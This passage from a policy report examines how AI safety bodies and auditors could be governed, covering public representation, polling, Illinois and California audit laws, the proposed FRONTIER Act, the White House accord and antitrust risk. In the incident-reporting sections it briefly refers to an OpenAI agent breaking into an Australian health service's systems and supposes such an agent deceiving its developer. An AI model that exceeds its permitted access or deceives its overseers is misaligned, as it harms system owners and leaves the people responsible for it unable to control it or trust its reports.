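A later experiment offers some support for including affected people. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 clothing buyers and 84 factories in Bangladesh. The buyers enforced a legal requirement for joint worker-manager safety committees at a randomly selected group of the factories. The committees became stronger and safety improved slightly, with no measurable loss of wages, jobs or productivity. Effects were largest in well-managed factories. These committees dealt with hazards that workers could see every day, so the result may not carry over to a board that sets rules for AI models.

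### Objections to outside representatives

Outsiders can have relevant knowledge even if they lack technical expertise, which is usually the first objection to including them. A patient who cannot judge a cybersecurity test may know what happens on a ward when a hospital's computers fail. Drug regulation uses both kinds of knowledge. The US Food and Drug Administration recruits patients and carers, trains them and checks them for conflicts of interest before they join its advisory committees. Most of its drug committees also have a consumer representative who can vote and an industry representative who cannot. The committees only advise the agency, but their members assess technical evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes adapting public engagement in drug development to AI.

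A more serious problem is that representatives of users and the public might leak confidential information. GNI forbids directors to disclose such information and can expel an organisation that does so. These rules deter leaks but cannot prevent them, and company directors are also tempted to leak. Boeing, for example, gave reporters unpublished details of an accident investigation.

Too much secrecy can also make a seat useless. In 2013 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI because legal restrictions prevented member companies from telling it about US government surveillance. Directors voting on a warning seldom need instructions for carrying out the attack, so an AI body could keep those within a small technical group. It would still need to give every director the severity of the weakness, the number of systems exposed and the date of the repair.

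Urgency is a reason to let staff act before a board meets. If an agent is inside someone's network, the developer should not have to wait for seven of nine directors to agree before stopping it or warning the owner. The board could review the emergency decision two weeks later. Outside reviewers can also work fairly quickly. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that can overrule the company on individual posts, decided two cases about the Israel–Hamas war in December 2023 within twelve days of announcing them. That is too slow for a break-in but quick enough for many disputes over publishing a test result.

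Outsiders may also represent no particular group. GNI's NGOs choose their representatives among themselves, and a random panel resembles the public but has no mandate from it. Trade unions have a stronger claim to represent people because workers can elect and replace union leaders. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, unions and clothing brands signed a binding safety agreement. Unions and brands had the same number of votes on its steering committee, which had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case.

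AI users have no comparable union, but some affected groups have organisations, including hospitals, nurses, small businesses and people with particular illnesses. These groups could elect directors by separate ballots and recall them. That would leave out anyone without an organisation, such as most rejected loan applicants, so a body might combine elected seats with a citizens' panel.

A consumer group that is paid $200,000 a year to take part in an AI body may hesitate to criticise it, but may be unable to send a representative without the money. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (October 2026) argues for giving worker and community organisations the resources to take part where key decisions are made.

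California has long let consumer advocates who take part in cases before its utilities commission recover the cost of lawyers and experts if the commission finds that they made a substantial contribution to its decision. Utility customers ultimately pay. Advocates don't have to agree with the utility to be paid, but small groups may struggle to cover their costs while they wait. Meta funded its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, putting in $130 million and later adding $150 million. It therefore cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, although the board will eventually depend on Meta's willingness to add more.

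### What the public wants

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an October article in Tech Policy Press, Austin (2026) argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Austin criticises both the private meetings between executives and officials and the SAFA plan's lack of government supervision.

Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Austin also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, in March, 76 per cent of Americans thought that businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI and 74 per cent thought that government was doing too little to regulate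 it, according to RetailWire's *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov’t Aren’t Doing Enough on AI Standards*.

Such answers depend partly on which alternatives respondents are given. Gallup also found that Americans preferred to keep safety and security rules even if development slowed, but 79 per cent of the same respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Someone who holds both views might support a short delay for testing but oppose a long one that let a foreign competitor move ahead.

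Support for safety rules also leaves open who should write them. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports on a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation. In that poll, 73 per cent supported mandatory safety measures together with approval by a government board before release, 7 per cent preferred no regulation, and the rest were unsure. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026 voters again chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered. A voluntary body with public directors would not give these voters what they chose, because a developer could still refuse to join.

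All of these polls questioned only Americans. The Australian patients whose health service an OpenAI agent entered had no part in them.

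## What the law requires of those who decide

A statute could enact the mandatory standards these voters chose. Lawmakers can also limit what the funders decide by forbidding financial ties between a developer and its auditor, licensing auditors, leaving the final decision to a public authority, or banning certain agreements among competitors.

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would create a federal system. The White House accord relies on the companies' promises.

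| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, large ones, every year | No | No | Yes, large ones, every year | They have promised to |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Whoever wants an audit | Whoever wants an audit | The developer, for the yearly audit | The company |
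| Who can disqualify an auditor? | No procedure | A state agency | A state agency | The Commerce Department, for licensed verifiers | Not announced |
| Who gets the findings? | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Not specified | The audited company | Federal officials, for licensed verifiers' assessments | Not announced |
| What can the public do? | Report incidents | Give advice, if the agency asks | Report an auditor's misconduct | Comment on draft regulations | Nothing announced |
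| When does it start? | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Audits within a year of enactment | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

### Illinois requires an audit

California, New York and Illinois all regulate frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York ask large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a policy commitment that developers describe for themselves.

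The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the auditor may still want the developer to hire it again the next year. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their own auditors, who reported many false readings.

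The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and it is unclear whether that would disqualify it.

An auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can require it to read the material on site and can restrict its note-taking. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The Act lists subjects that the framework must cover, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass the audit by following them.

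The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer itself decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain its reasons as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted version, so excessive redaction may be hard to detect.

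A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the Act gives injured people no new right to sue.

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Developers normally have 72 hours to report, far less time than OpenAI took to warn Services Australia. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would probably have counted only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The report would have gone to the state, with no duty to tell the server's owner.

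The Act's whistleblower protections bar a developer from punishing its safety staff for reporting a serious danger to state or federal authorities, a manager or certain colleagues. They don't cover reports to outside evaluators, or even to the auditor the Act requires. Employees in the position of OpenAI's dismissed researchers, who disagreed with the company about what they could tell outsiders, would have to look to other laws for protection.

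Large developers also each pay a share of the state's costs of administering the Act, but they get no vote in return. Illinois has thus separated funding from control for the officials who enforce the Act, but not for the auditors.

### California regulates auditors

California's SB 813 lets a state agency approve AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must, by 1 January 2028, write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for instance over a conflict of interest or a false statement.

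A verifier can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the verifier is free of the company's control. Each year, the verifier must report to the agency and the legislature any changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

The public has a weaker role than the industry in writing the criteria. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It is to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations, among others, only "as appropriate". It could invite them to the working groups, but it doesn't have to.

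An earlier version would have given private bodies much more power. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that California's attorney general would have designated these bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A body's decision to certify a model could therefore have made it harder for people who had no vote in that decision to win compensation.

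The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill at that stage. Legislators later removed the presumption. Under the law as passed, a court can consider an audit as evidence but does not have to treat it as decisive.

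AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an AI audit needed to comply with California law must register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not examine their own work or assign someone to audit a former employer if that person had an important role in the audited matter in the previous twelve months.

The rule on taking a job with the audited company is looser. An earlier draft barred auditors from accepting one for twelve months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company as soon as that work ends. The prospect of a job might soften the auditor's findings even if nobody mentioned it.

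Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency. The agency can investigate and, after giving the auditor a chance to respond, remove it from the registry. But outsiders may have little to base a complaint on, because the auditor gives its report to the audited company and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of the new independence standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

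### The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would put verifiers under a federal official. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers by size, measured over the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its safety framework.
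- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A licensed verifier would also assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

The licensed assessment would go further than the Illinois audit, because the verifier could conclude that the framework itself is too weak. An under secretary of commerce would license only applicants that had shown they were independent of the AI industry, and would write rules on disclosing funding sources. Expert panels would advise on licences, and the public could comment on the draft regulations, as it can on most federal rules.

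Safety measures would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to the businesses that use it, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the model could meet this standard even if the people harmed would get none of the benefit. A public member might weigh those people's losses differently, but the bill's licensing rules don't give affected parties a vote.

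Fathom (2026), which also supports this bill, says the bill aims to create a competitive market in which the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to record every weakness they find, but the incentive may be weak if nobody notices a poor assessment until an accident, since catastrophic accidents are rare. If developers can choose their verifier, they may also prefer the most lenient one.

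Fathom also wants the government to have the power to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without that power, a developer could leave a serious fault unrepaired for months after a verifier reported it.

The bill's definition of a reportable incident is broader than the Illinois one because it includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt, so the Medicare breach would have a better chance of qualifying.

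Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July. It was referred first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the science committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, as part of a larger package. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December. According to the office of Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It could therefore replace Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

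### The accord leaves the details to the companies

The signatories of the White House accord of 29 September have also made commitments that don't depend on these laws. CNA reports that on 3 December they agreed with the administration that by the end of the month they would hire an external auditor, form an internal monitoring team and announce how they would set up internal controls to stop models entering computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by then an independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to meet and review compliance.

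The companies could therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. An auditor that helped write the standards during that month would later use them to check a company. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will forbid auditors in California from evaluating their own work.

The White House statement doesn't cover who will receive the auditor's report, whether anyone must publish it or what happens if a company misses a deadline. A company that broke its promise would face criticism and perhaps the administration's displeasure, which could matter to a government contractor. But a person harmed by a breach has no claim under the accord.

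### When competitors may agree

Antitrust law can make an agreement illegal even if every member of a safety body voted for it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, such as price-fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

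Agreeing on how to test models is usually the safest form of cooperation. If six developers use the same test for hacking risk, their customers can compare the results, and each developer can decide for itself what to do about a bad score. The developers should still keep prices and launch plans out of the discussions.

Members take a greater legal risk if they agree to punish a bad score. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner alleged that a trade association had unfairly refused to approve its product, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. An AI body could face a similar claim if it failed a small developer's model and members that run data centres agreed not to host that model. Its defence would be stronger if it used a published test, offered an appeal and left each data centre free to decide.

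A joint delay directly limits when companies can compete. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down on the grounds that racing makes AI dangerous.

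The comparison isn't exact, because the engineers banned price competition altogether, whereas developers might agree to wait 30 days so that an outsider can finish a test that makes their products comparable. That would be easier to defend than common limits like those Pachocki proposed, which would restrict how capable anyone's models could become. A court might also give weight to evidence of a specific danger, but a company would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

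There is good reason to be suspicious of industry pacts on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, partly by arranging that none would install them before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. A joint timetable can prevent premature releases by reckless companies, but it can also keep a careful company from adopting a safeguard that would embarrass its rivals.

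Section 1 applies to agreements, so a company can delay its own model without this risk. Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pointed to their companies' own decisions to pause testing and releases that fell short on safety. Encouragement from the White House offers limited protection for an agreement. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices merely because federal officials had known about their scheme or tacitly approved it. The AI companies would need a statute that clearly permits their agreement. They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan but doesn't stop private lawsuits.

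### How voting rules affect the legal risk

In 2004 Congress gave standards bodies some protection in antitrust suits, but only if their procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying body's work on standards. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses.

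SAFA would find it hard to meet those conditions if its three founders held all the votes. A balance rule that limited developers to a third of the votes would help, as would a right of appeal for companies outside the body. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, and it probably would not cover an agreement among those companies to delay their products.

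Open membership alone does not stop one industry from packing a vote. In the 1980s, members of the National Fire Protection Association were due to vote on whether its electrical code should accept plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid their expenses. It lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though the steel companies had technically followed the association's rules. The extra votes would have mattered much less if each interest group's votes had been counted separately, as they are at NERC.

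A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after committee members used its name to cast doubt on the safety of a company's boiler device. One of those members worked for a competitor of the company. SAFA could reduce this risk by keeping developers' employees out of decisions about rivals' models.

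Government approval protects a body from antitrust law more reliably if officials supervise its decisions. North Carolina's dental board had six dentists, a hygienist and one consumer member when it ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it was not immune from antitrust law, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise its actions. If a state let developers run a licensing body for AI, officials would need the power to review and overturn its decisions for the body to be immune. The SEC supervises FINRA this way.

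### Amodei's proposal and the advantage of incumbents

On 30 November Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. If Congress imposed a delay, developers would no longer need to agree on one among themselves. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a law, even if it would hurt their rivals.

Testing by an agency would leave the decision with public officials, while testing by licensed organisations could leave developers some influence if they choose and pay their testers. An agency could prevent this by assigning the testers itself and paying them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial. Neither the state laws nor the parts of the accord announced so far provide for this.

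Critics such as Sacks object that mandatory testing favours the companies that already lead. The Illinois law partly addresses the concern about fixed costs, because it requires only one audit per developer per year, regardless of how many models the developer has, and exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessments only of even larger companies. Under the Act, the under secretary could raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so smaller developers would have little reason to fear that the requirement would later be extended to them.

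But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that had raised $12 billion and spent it all on AI development, but earned only $100 million, would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not as very large. It would need the yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework, but no licensed verifier would have to judge whether the framework was good enough. If it had no revenue, it would not need the audit either. Congress could close this gap by basing the duty on what a model can do, but the established developers know most about measuring that and would probably have a large part in writing the test.
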